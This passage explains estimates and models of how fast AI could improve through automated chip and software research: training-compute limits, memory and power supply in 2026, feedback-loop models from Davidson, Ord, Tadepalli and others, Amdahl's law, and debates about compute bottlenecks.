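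The estimate in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* depends heavily on batch size. Larger batches mean fewer training steps, but beyond a *critical batch size*, extra tokens improve each step less and less. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) found in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* that the critical batch size grows mainly with the amount of training data. Epoch AI's article uses their formula, which raises the efficient limit from 2 × 10^28 to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP.

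*Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) later found a similar dependence on data and none on model size. The correction still relies on a very long extrapolation. At 3 × 10^30 FLOP, the formula implies batches of about 340 million tokens for a model of some 160 trillion parameters, while the largest model Zhang and colleagues trained had 1.2 billion. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also tried an even more generous rule for batch size, which raised the limit to 3 × 10^33 FLOP, but they considered that rather optimistic.

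Even at ordinary scales, the need to coordinate chips limits how much a developer can speed up training by adding more of them. In a simulation in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), using eight times as many H100s to train a 70-billion-parameter model made each step only 3.75 times as fast, and splitting the model further did not make it any faster.

In 2024, Epoch AI expected training runs to reach the original limit of 2 × 10^28 FLOP in about three years. The largest known run was then about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so at growth of four to five times a year, it would take closer to four years. Reaching the corrected limit would take another three or four years. Data might run short first, because a run at the absolute limit would need 8 quadrillion tokens, and Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that 0.4 to 20 quadrillion would be available by 2030.

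### Room for more chips

Davidson and colleagues measure the room for chip production by the energy that chips could use. They estimated in early 2025 that data centres consumed 1–1.5% of the world's electricity and that AI accounted for 10–20% of this, or 0.1–0.3% of the total. They then multiplied the possible increases:

| Step | Increase |
|---|---|
| AI's share of electricity rises to 10–30% | 100-fold |
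| Solar power on Earth expands the energy supply | 3,000-fold |
| Collectors in space capture the Sun's whole output | A further billionfold |

The first two steps give a factor of 300,000, which they round down to 5 orders of magnitude. Space adds 9 more, a factor of a billion. This is roughly consistent with the Earth intercepting only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light.

People use about 20 terawatts of power in total. If the 3,000-fold increase in the middle, Earth-based step applies to that figure, it would require about a third of all the sunlight that reaches the planet, including what falls on the oceans. The calculation leaves out the materials and factories needed to make the solar panels and chips, so it gives only an upper limit.

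Gains from more energy and more efficient chips multiply, so 6 orders of magnitude from chip technology and 5 from Earth-based energy could raise total computing by 11. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) equates every three orders of magnitude with a jump in ability like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, if past trends continue. An increase of 11 would therefore bring nearly four such jumps from hardware alone.

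But a single training run could not use all that computing power. An increase of 11 orders of magnitude from 5 × 10^25 FLOP would give 5 × 10^36 FLOP, about 250,000 times the absolute limit for a three-month run. Unless delays fell or batches grew enormously, most of the new chips would have to run copies of models or train many models separately.

### What limits supply in 2026

Companies are far below these ceilings, but they can't buy all the hardware they want. Memory is especially scarce. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside an AI processor, comes mainly from a few manufacturers. One of them, SK Hynix, said in October 2026 that demand for memory would exceed supply through 2030. It gave as reasons the difficulty of the most advanced manufacturing and the long time needed to build factories, according to TechRadar's *RAM 'demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030'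 warns SK Hynix*. One new $13 billion SK Hynix plant is not scheduled to open until 2030, according to *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*, from the Czech news site Root.cz.

Samsung has already allocated all of its 2027 supply of HBM4, the current generation, and expects the shortage to get worse that year and continue in 2028. According to the Russian report *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (CNews, 2026), Samsung attributes this to the next generations of memory, which will have larger chips with more metal layers. Fewer of these chips fit on each silicon wafer, so for a time, improving the memory will make it harder to produce enough of it.

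Memory makers benefit when customers expect a long shortage, and TechRadar notes that they have a reason to talk up future profits. But customers seem to believe the forecasts. Samsung has signed long-term agreements with ten large buyers that cover 60–70% of its production capacity, and SK Hynix has signed similar agreements for more than half of its planned capacity in 2027 and 2028. Howell (2026) warns in *Beyond the Memory Cycle* that the current investment could eventually lead to overcapacity.

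The power capacity of AI data centres is growing fast, but power is hard to get where it is needed. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3-fold a year. Each new site needs generators and a grid connection that can carry the load. Epoch AI's plan for 23 sites would use spare capacity at existing gas power plants instead of supplying 10 gigawatts to one campus.

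The price of electricity matters much less than its availability. Ho and colleagues calculated that five years of electricity for an H100 would cost about $3,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with $30,000 for the chip. Money doesn't seem to be the tightest limit either. Based on a study of Anthropic's expansion, Epoch AI argued in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for leading developers.

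Growth can also continue during a shortage. Broadcom's TPU shipments rose sharply in the third quarter of 2026 despite scarce memory. Buyers would presumably have installed more if they could.

### Why distance does not determine speed

The time needed to reach a ceiling is the number of doublings left multiplied by the time each doubling takes. Physical limits determine how many doublings are left, but not how long each one takes.

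| Ceiling | Doublings left | Years if each takes one year | Years if each takes three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present chip technology (207-fold) | 8 | 8 | 23 |
| Landauer's limit (3-million-fold) | 22 | 22 | 65 |
| Earth-based energy (300,000-fold) | 18 | 18 | 55 |

Progress in chip efficiency can slow long before it nears a physical limit. According to figures that Ho and colleagues cite, operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000, and every 2.7 years after that. Progress slowed by almost half because engineers had run into other obstacles, even though chips were still many millions of times less efficient than Landauer's limit allows.

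Davidson and colleagues likewise warn that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before it reaches any physical limit. But if progress is already accelerating, they argue, a more distant limit gives it longer to accelerate, so it can reach a higher top speed. Something else has to cause the acceleration, such as AI systems that improve chip designs faster than further improvements become harder to find.

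## Models of AI that designs and builds its own hardware

AI that designs better chips could speed up hardware progress if those chips let it do more design work. The idea comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Davidson and colleagues quote Good's conclusion that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make".

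The improvement in this argument can come from hardware as well as software. Suppose an AI system designs a chip that does twice as much computation per dollar. The system's owner can then run twice as many copies of the same program for the same money, and all the copies can work on the next chip. Each upgrade is a hardware substitution because the program stays the same. The process still meets Yampolskiy's requirement for recursive improvement, because the AI engineers the new chip instead of buying more of an old one.

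I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that it may not, because ideas could become too hard to find or another part of the process could hold up the loop.

### Three feedback loops

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson and colleagues describe feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production. In the software loop, AI improves training methods, data and ways of using a trained model. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia (chip design), TSMC (chip manufacturing) and ASML (machines that print circuits on silicon), so existing factories can make better chips. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials and build and run new factories, so the number of chips grows.

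| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates alone | Chance in combination with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a leading model; less for later tuning | 50% | — |
| Chip technology | Months to adapt factories, and many more to make the chips | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 90% |

A loop accelerates if each advance takes less time than the one before. The percentages assume that AI does all the work in the loop, and they leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles. Davidson and colleagues call the percentages very rough. The supporting analysis, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), is a rough research note, as is their work on physical limits.

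Chip production has the highest chance of accelerating because the argument for it is simple. If robots can build everything that a robot factory needs, doubling the number of robots doubles how many new ones they can build in a given time. Growth then continues at a steady rate, and any improvement in the robots makes it accelerate. Scarce raw materials could slow this growth, though Davidson and colleagues argue that innovation has more than made up for such shortages in the past. But this loop also takes the longest to complete, and it depends on advanced robotics, where AI has progressed relatively slowly.

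Delays vary within the chip technology loop too. Factories can often start printing a new chip design within weeks, but a better lithography machine has to be built and installed before they can use it. An AI company also needs hundreds of thousands of chips, so a new chip is of little use to it until manufacturers have made many of them. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled about every 12 months, so Davidson and colleagues estimate that manufacturers would need about a year to make as many new chips as already exist. A company could equip its largest training runs sooner by giving them a bigger share of the new chips.

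These delays could shrink as technology improves. Davidson and colleagues point out that a fruit fly population, and with it the total amount of brain tissue, can double in about a day. This shows that a physical system can copy its computing parts very quickly, but a fly's brain can't run any program it is given, and a factory might need longer to make hardware that can.

### When each improvement comes faster than the last

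Research tends to get harder because people find the easy improvements first. Suppose that each doubling of all the research done so far produces r doublings of computation per dollar. Each doubling of computation then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. If AI does the research on a fixed budget, the previous doubling has also provided twice as many AI researchers. Assuming that they work twice as fast as half their number would, the next doubling takes

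2^(1/r) / 2

times as long as the last.

| r | Research needed for the next doubling, relative to the last | Time needed, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 2 times | The same |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times |
| 5 | 1.15 times | 0.57 times |

Progress accelerates only if r is greater than 1, meaning that each doubling of research input yields more than one doubling of output. For hardware, Davidson and colleagues cite historical data that imply an r of about 5. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that computation per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. At that rate, computation per dollar doubles five times in about eight and a half years, so the two figures imply that the world's research input on hardware doubled about once in each such period.

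An r of 5 overstates what more thinking could achieve by itself. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the figure covers all inputs to hardware research and would be lower for thinking alone. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain why. They note that an influential study of research productivity by Nicholas Bloom and other economists measures research in dollars, which pay for equipment as well as researchers' time. If AI doubled the amount of thinking, chip companies would not automatically have twice as many test wafers or measuring instruments.

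If thinking and equipment were equally important, doubling only the thinking would speed up research by a factor of 1.41 instead of 2, and would produce 2.5 doublings of computation per dollar. Davidson and colleagues also expect returns to fall as chips approach their physical limits, but they still think r is likely above 1.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that in industries such as semiconductors, a 1% rise in the level of technology increases annual progress by well under 1%, so growth eventually slows. That figure holds the number of researchers constant, but in a hardware loop, better chips also run more AI researchers. With an r of 5, a 1% rise in computation per dollar would increase annual progress by 0.8% directly and by another 1% through the additional researchers. The total of 1.8% is above 1%, so growth would accelerate.

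### A worked example

Suppose AI does all the research on chips, r is 5, and the first doubling of computing power takes 12 months. The 12-month figure is optimistic, since growth of 1.5-fold a year means doubling takes more than 20 months.

The example assumes that research effort rises in proportion to computing power. Chan and colleagues' estimate of the possible AI workforce shows how this could work. They calculate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On tests of AI research, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If its models were good enough to do the work, OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers (between 2 million and 200 million, allowing for error). Chips that were twice as fast would double the number.

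Each doubling takes 0.57 times as long as the one before, so the first four take 12, 6.9, 4.0 and 2.3 months. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 28 months. That is impossible, so at least one of the assumptions must fail before then.

One doubtful assumption is that research loses nothing when more copies work in parallel. As Erdil's calculations showed, new chips have mostly made it cheaper to run many copies of a model and have done less to speed up each copy. A larger AI workforce might duplicate work or have to wait for earlier results. If twice as many copies did research only 1.5 times as fast, each doubling would take about 0.77 times as long as the last. If instead the copies lost nothing by working in parallel but the amount of equipment stayed fixed, each doubling would take 0.81 times as long as the last, assuming thinking and equipment are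 equally important. The first four doublings would then take 12, 9.7, 7.9 and 6.4 months. Progress would still accelerate, but much less.

Manufacturing time changes the result more. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) cites a 2021 statement by the Semiconductor Industry Association that processing a silicon wafer takes about 12 weeks on average, and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced chips. The manufacturer then has to assemble and test the chips, and the customer has to install them. Suppose this takes at least six months, however quickly AI finishes the design, and each new generation of chips doubles computing power.

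| Doubling | No minimum (months) | Six-month minimum (months) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Third | 4.0 | 6 |
| Fourth | 2.3 | 6 |
| Fifth | 1.3 | 6 |
| Total | 26 | 37 |

Growth in computing power stops accelerating at the third doubling and stays at fourfold per year. Eight doublings, roughly what present chip technology might still allow, take 55 months instead of 28.

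This result depends on each generation bringing a fixed gain. If the AI researchers kept working while the factories were busy, and the next generation used all their discoveries, each generation could improve by more than the last. In the same model, the first three six-month rounds would then multiply computing power by 2.8, 7.8 and about 630. Such leaps are implausible, partly because engineers learn from building one generation what will work in the next, and partly because the third would far exceed the limits of present chip technology. But the example shows that a minimum delay does not always stop acceleration.

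### Generation time

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains this difference by separating *generation time*, the time that one trip around a feedback loop takes, from doubling time. The two are related by

doubling time = generation time / log₂(gain per round)

In the example with growing gains, each generation still takes six months, but the doubling time falls from 4.1 months to 2.0 and then to less than three weeks, so growth is faster than exponential. Computing power is still finite on any given date, because only two generations fit in a year and each multiplies computing power by a finite amount.

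Economic models of AI progress usually treat improvement as continuous and leave out the time each round of improvement takes. When returns are high enough, their equations reach infinity on a particular date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord proves that a loop with separate rounds can reach a singularity only if the rounds shorten fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. Rounds lasting 1 year, then ½, ¼ and so on all fit into two years. If they instead last 1 year, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their total length has no limit, and no gain per round is large enough to produce a singularity.

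In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a hardware loop that would satisfy this condition. In his loop, as in Yudkowsky's teenage calculation, each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the last. This works only if research never gets harder and factories speed up along with the researchers. Ord notes that real chip progress has needed more and more labour and capital, and that there are practical limits on how quickly a new generation of chips can follow the last.

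Ord does not expect any real system to reach infinity. He is interested in when acceleration ends, and thinks a minimum generation time is one likely thing to end it. In the sequence he finds plausible, AI progress starts as exponential growth at the pace set by human researchers. It accelerates as AI shortens each round, then settles into a faster exponential when the rounds can't get shorter. Later it levels off as improvements run out. The steady part again assumes that each round brings a fixed proportional gain.

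Ord's examples of generation times range from seconds to decades. An AI can redesign its harness in seconds, but if the model inside stays the same, the gains will probably soon run out. Training a better model takes months. Developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method used to print the most advanced chips, could take decades. A hardware loop can improve chip designs in the meantime, but the slowest steps will limit it once the faster ones yield little further improvement.

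Davidson and colleagues argue that the minimum need not be fixed, because AI could shorten the delays, for example by finding faster ways to build chip factories. In their fastest scenario, software first improves by at least six orders of magnitude, and the resulting AI cuts the hardware delays before the hardware loops begin. If the six-month minimum in the worked example fell to three months, computing power would grow 16-fold a year instead of fourfold. Acceleration would last longer, but it would still end at the new minimum.

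A feedback loop can be disruptive without accelerating. Ord considers a case where AI makes progress ten times as fast as human researchers would. The growth curve would have the same shape, but each year would bring a decade's worth of advances.

### How much of chip development AI already does

Computers have helped to design computers for decades, and better chips can run better chip-design software. The loop that Davidson and colleagues describe would differ mainly in that AI would do more of the work. AI now helps with particular stages.

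A digital chip starts as a specification. Engineers turn the specification into *register-transfer-level* (RTL) code, which describes how data moves through the chip from one clock tick to the next. They then verify that the code meets the specification, arrange the circuits on the chip, and check timing and power. Finally, a factory makes the chip and engineers test it.

Google's AlphaChip helps lay out chips by deciding where to place large blocks of circuitry. Chan and colleagues cite it as evidence that AI already aids chip design, but chip-design researchers outside Google have disputed how well it performs against conventional layout software and skilled engineers. Genewein and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and tests programs, has optimised production chip circuits.

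The largest gains claimed in 2026 are in design code and verification. According to Wang, Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, reports productivity gains of up to tenfold on some of this work and says one validation process fell from five weeks to less than a day. Its competitor Synopsys reports producing validated RTL code up to 50 times as fast in a demonstration. Both companies chose the tasks and the baselines, and none of these figures measures the time to deliver a finished chip.

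Wang divides a project's time into stages to see how such gains might affect the whole project. The shares in the table are assumptions for a chip taken all the way to testing, not industry data.

| Stage | Assumed share of time | Examples of AI or faster computing |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and design code | 15% | AlphaEvolve; design assistants |
| Verification and debugging | 35% | Cadence and Synopsys agents |
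| Integration, layout and physical checks | 20% | AlphaChip |
| Manufacturing, assembly and production tests | 20% | Faster calculation of the masks that carry circuit patterns; better factory scheduling |
| Testing and approving the finished design | 10% | Better choice and ordering of tests |

If Synopsys's 50-fold speed-up applied to all the design code and verification, which together take half the time, the whole project would still be less than twice as fast. If AI instantly finished everything that comes before manufacturing, the project would be about 3.3 times as fast. In Wang's middle scenario, with slower gains and some extra work to keep track of the checks, it would be 1.47 times as fast.

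Manufacturing has changed less. Nvidia, TSMC and Synopsys reported making some mask calculations 40 to 60 times as fast, but a factory must still carry out the physical steps on the wafer. According to a 2026 industry analysis cited by Wang, AI has raised the output of some factory equipment by about 3–5%. A chip might not arrive any sooner if another machine on the production line is the bottleneck.

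AI could save more time by preventing mistakes. In a 2024 industry survey that Wang cites, only 14% of specialised chip projects produced a working chip at the first attempt, and 75% fell behind schedule. The survey had a commercial sponsor and relied on companies' own reports. If a faulty design reaches the factory, the company may have to correct it and wait another three to five months for new wafers. Better verification could therefore shorten the generation time even if it slightly lengthened the design stage.

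These examples mostly measure how quickly engineers can finish a given design, whereas r measures how much better chips become as research grows. AI could make chip companies more productive without yet improving chips fast enough to drive a feedback loop.

### Why software may improve first

Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, expect software to matter more than hardware in the near term. An AI company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. AI systems are also improving quickly at AI research, most of which is digital and much of which has clear measures of success.

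Davidson and colleagues expect the same order. AI companies can record how their own staff work and train models on the records, but much of the knowledge in chip research is held at other companies, where experienced engineers pass it on to apprentices. Chip research tasks are also more varied, and an AI often needs a physical experiment to test a new idea. Davidson is also one of Chan's co-authors, so the two groups are not entirely independent.

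Shorter delays can matter more than higher returns. For software, Chan and colleagues use estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, well below the hardware figure of 5. Their calculation starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, and each doubling takes 0.76 times as long as the last. The first four doublings therefore take 4.5, 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months, or 12.5 months in total. Software would have almost completed its fourth doubling by the time hardware in the worked example finished its first.

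But the software calculation includes no minimum time for each generation. A leading model takes about three months to train, so by the third doubling, software would have to improve faster than companies could train new models from scratch. Companies could keep improving an existing model through further training or a better harness, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much improvement that would allow.

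The software estimates of r are also uncertain. They come from three areas of AI research, and in two of them the 90% range extends below 1. Computing power grew rapidly over the period the estimates cover, so some of the progress attributed to software research may have depended on better chips or more of them. Chan and colleagues accept that r might be lower if the supply of chips stopped growing.

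*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* roughly estimates that a one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities would have to increase research productivity by at least 15% for the software loop to keep accelerating progress without extra inputs. Reports from AI engineers suggest that the increase is currently about 9%. The effect has been growing, so the loop could become strong enough later.

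*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) estimates whether software could drive an intelligence explosion with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. Its model distinguishes progress in *capability*, which lets AI do a larger share of research tasks, from progress in *efficiency*, which lets the same chips do more work on the research tasks AI can already perform.

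Growth accelerates into an explosion only if AI's efficiency and capability both improve enough. If only efficiency improves, companies have plenty of AI labour for some tasks but still have to wait for people to do the others. Improving capability alone lets AI do more kinds of work, but companies have to spread the same computing power more thinly.

| Kind of progress | Central estimate of returns | 95% range |
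|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

As with r, a return above 1 means that doubling research effort brings more than one doubling of progress. Both central estimates are above 1, though the estimate for efficiency is only just above it. Tadepalli drew random values for the uncertain quantities and found an explosion in 49% of the simulations. This is close to Davidson and colleagues' 50% for the software loop, but the agreement doesn't make either figure precise. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of Tadepalli's simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model also leaves out researchers' need for computing power for training and experiments, and this need could prevent an explosion even when both returns are above 1.

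Tadepalli calculates the supply of AI research labour by multiplying efficiency by physical computing power. He holds computing power fixed because he thinks chips are unlikely to be part of the feedback loop over such a short period. More chips would add research labour in the same way as an improvement in efficiency. Efficiency was the weaker kind of progress in 80% of the simulations, so new hardware might keep progress accelerating when software alone fell slightly short, provided the chips arrived in time.

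## Delays outside the machine

Each cycle of a hardware loop takes at least as long as the factory needs to deliver the chips, however quickly AI finishes the design. Smaller jobs face delays too, because a machine often has to wait for web servers, laboratory equipment and people, which don't speed up along with it.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967, the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that adding processors to a computer would bring limited gains, because some parts of a program have to run in sequence. The formula that bears his name applies to any job that speeds up only in part:

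overall speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / k)

Here s is the share of the original time that stays the same, and k is the speed-up of everything else.

Suppose a project takes 100 days, 80 of them spent thinking and 20 waiting for test results, so that s is 20%. On a machine a thousand times as fast, the thinking takes about two hours, but the project still takes just over 20 days, about a fifth of the original time. An infinitely fast machine would save only those two hours more.

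| Share of time spent waiting | Speed-up with a machine 10 times as fast | 1,000 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 20 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 |

A short delay outside the machine can take up most of a job's time once the machine is faster. If waiting is 1% of the time a job takes today, it will be 91% after the rest of the job speeds up a thousandfold.

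The formula gives the time to finish one job, not the number of jobs a machine can handle. In the 100-day example, the fast machine is busy for two hours out of 20 days. With enough test equipment, it could run about 250 such projects at once, though each would still take 20 days.

### A faster system finds its channels slower

A faster system also loses more thinking to the same delay. If a web server takes 0.1 seconds to reply, a system sped up a thousandfold loses as much thinking as the original would have lost in 100 seconds. Limited bandwidth has the same effect. A one-gigabyte file takes 8 seconds to arrive over a one-gigabit connection, which for the faster system is like waiting more than two hours at its original speed.

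This already happens on a smaller scale with existing chips. During a 0.1-second wait, a model that writes 100 tokens per second could write 10 tokens, while a model running on Taalas's HC1 chip could write 1,700.

*Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, a forum essay with hardware figures from around 2011, imagines a brain-like AI that thinks a million times as fast as a person. It would do a year of thinking in about 30 seconds. A reply from a distant website would seem to it to take a day or two, and only minds in the same building could hold a conversation. The essay predicts that distant groups of such minds would drift apart, as human cultures did before fast communication, because each group would have new ideas faster than it could share them. Parallel copies of an AI in different data centres might also struggle to coordinate, although present models are far slower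 than the AI in the essay.

### Ways to wait less

The essay proposes copying most of the internet to local storage to avoid slow connections. A solid-state drive in the same machine can return data in about 0.1 milliseconds, a thousandth of the time a web server might take. That reduction would offset a thousandfold increase in the system's speed. The download is slow, but the system needs to make it only once. However, a local copy can't provide today's prices or replies to emails.

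Simulation can replace some physical tests. If a car designer simulates a crash on the same hardware that runs the AI, a faster machine speeds up both the design work and the test. But HC1 can run only one language model, so a designer using it would still need an ordinary computer for the crash simulation, which would run no faster than before. A simulation also leaves out whatever its builders don't know about, so designers eventually need to test a real car.

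Parallel experiments help most when no test depends on the result of another. Suppose an engineer wants to find the highest of 1,024 temperature settings at which a material survives for a day, and already knows that it survives the lowest. With one oven, the engineer can test the middle of the range, rule out half the settings and repeat, which takes ten days. With 31 ovens, each day's tests divide the range by 32, so the search takes two days. With 1,023 ovens, the engineer can test all the remaining settings at once and finish in one day. More ovens would not shorten the search further, because one test takes a day.

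Other delays come from people, such as a customer who takes a week to choose between two designs or a planning authority that holds a public hearing. A local copy or a simulation cannot grant legal permission to build. In the United States, local opposition ended at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

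### Slow experiments or scarce scientists?

Loosemore and Goertzel take seriously one of the bottlenecks on Sandberg's list, the need to gather information by experiment. They compare it to the saying that nine women can't make a baby in one month. They concede that some crucial experiments might be impossible to hurry, like pregnancy, but it is hard to know in advance which ones. A laboratory studying chip manufacture may have to wait for a silicon crystal to grow, while a cleverer one might get the same information from a series of tiny, quick experiments.

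Loosemore and Goertzel argue mainly from what research lacks today. Companies complain that scientists are expensive and hard to find, but "they do not complain that nature is just too slow". For nature to be the limit as well, laboratories would already have to be using the fastest possible experimental methods while still short of scientists. Loosemore and Goertzel find such a coincidence implausible, as in their reply on light-speed delay. They expect that if the world had twice as many scientists, some would find quicker ways to do experiments.

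This shows that talent is a bottleneck now, but not that it would remain one. A company whose projects are 80% thinking and 20% waiting for natural processes has good reason to want more scientists. If the thinking became a thousand times faster, the same projects would be 99.6% waiting, and those natural processes would become the main limit on progress.

Loosemore and Goertzel count a hundredfold gain as an explosion. A machine a thousand times as fast would reach that gain only if waiting took up no more than about 0.9% of the original time. Their case therefore depends on fast thinkers removing most of the waiting, and they might well remove a lot of it. If better methods cut the tests in the 100-day project from 20 days to two, the overall speed-up would rise from about 5 times to about 48 times.

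How much delay better instruments can remove depends on the question. One might measure the speed of a chemical reaction in less time. But if doctors want to know whether patients are alive five years after an operation, they have to wait five years. Early signs may predict the result, but doctors can trust those signs only after checking them against what happened to earlier patients. Loosemore and Goertzel suggest that a 1,000H AGI could bring a thousand years of science in one year, provided that the speed of physical experiments does not become a significant factor.

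### AI research as a test case

AI researchers usually test an idea by training a model with it and seeing whether the model improves. These experiments don't have to wait for slow physical processes such as crystal growth, but they do need time on chips. If AI systems take over the thinking, progress will depend on how well extra thinking can make up for a fixed supply of computing power.

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ. Suppose researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power. If companies respond by using 2% more computing power per researcher, σ is 2. When σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either holds back the work. When σ is zero, they are like bicycle frames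 and wheels, where extra wheels are useless without more frames.

If the two inputs start out equally important, computing power stays fixed and research labour becomes L times as large, the usual formula for the pace of research is

pace = (½ + ½ L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

When σ is 0.5, this becomes 1 / (½ + ½ / L), which is Amdahl's law with half the time spent waiting. For any σ below 1, the pace can never exceed 2^(σ/(1 − σ)), however much labour is available.

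Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from AI companies' spending, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it per employee that wages' share of the spending fell. This pattern implies a σ of 2.58, which would make labour and computing power strong substitutes.

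Leading models also grew much larger during those years, which made it more expensive to test an idea at close to full size. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis using the number of these near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power. The cost of each experiment had risen faster than wages, and they estimated σ at −0.10. σ can't be negative in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On this reading, extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without more experiments.

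The difference could decide whether AI can improve explosively through software alone. If σ is above 1, it could, as long as new ideas don't become too hard to find. If σ is below 1, extra AI labour soon stops helping. An explosion would then require each advance to make the next so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could set one off by themselves. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible.

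Whitfill and Wu's data can't settle the matter, because they had no yearly figures for research computing. They assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same every year, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a very different split for OpenAI that year, with 90% of research and development computing going to experiments and 10% to final training runs, although the two sources may define the categories differently.

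Whitfill and Wu co-wrote that later paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive. It suggests that companies could give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### How tight is the computing bottleneck?

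Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), which he describes as a rough research note, argues that the bottleneck is weaker than it looks. He begins with the sceptics' case, which uses values of σ from other parts of the economy. One such estimate, for labour and capital in US manufacturing, is about 0.7. The table applies the formula above to that estimate and several others.

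| σ | Where the value comes from | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0 | Whitfill and Wu, counting near-frontier experiments | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | Amdahl's law with half the time spent waiting | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | Close to the estimate for US manufacturing | 5 | 6 |
| 0.83 | Low end of Davidson's likely range | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | High end of Davidson's likely range | 32 | No ceiling |
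| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu, counting computing power | 330 | No ceiling |

Davidson thinks the ceiling implied by the manufacturing figure is far too low. It would mean that if trillions of superintelligent researchers joined an AI company tomorrow, its algorithms would improve only about six times as fast. He finds any ceiling below 10 implausible, and is doubtful even about 30. Such researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, learn more from small models and make every piece of software more efficient. A washing-machine factory has far fewer such opportunities. This is a judgement about what superintelligent researchers could do, and he accepts that a sceptic could maintain that the ceiling is low.

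He also doubts that the economic estimates apply to such a large change. They usually come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would raise research labour by several orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Davidson cites, the median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one.

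Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods, probably because companies eventually reorganise to use whatever they have in abundance. A human company might take years to reorganise, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could do it in days or weeks.

The number of experiments may not be fixed either. When an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments count, since some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing power, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it has. But the number of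 AI researchers grew quickly over the same period, which may have prevented a slowdown.

Davidson concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1. Within that range, a shortage of computing power would hardly affect the early stages of an explosion but could matter a lot later. He gives a 10–40% chance that AI could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

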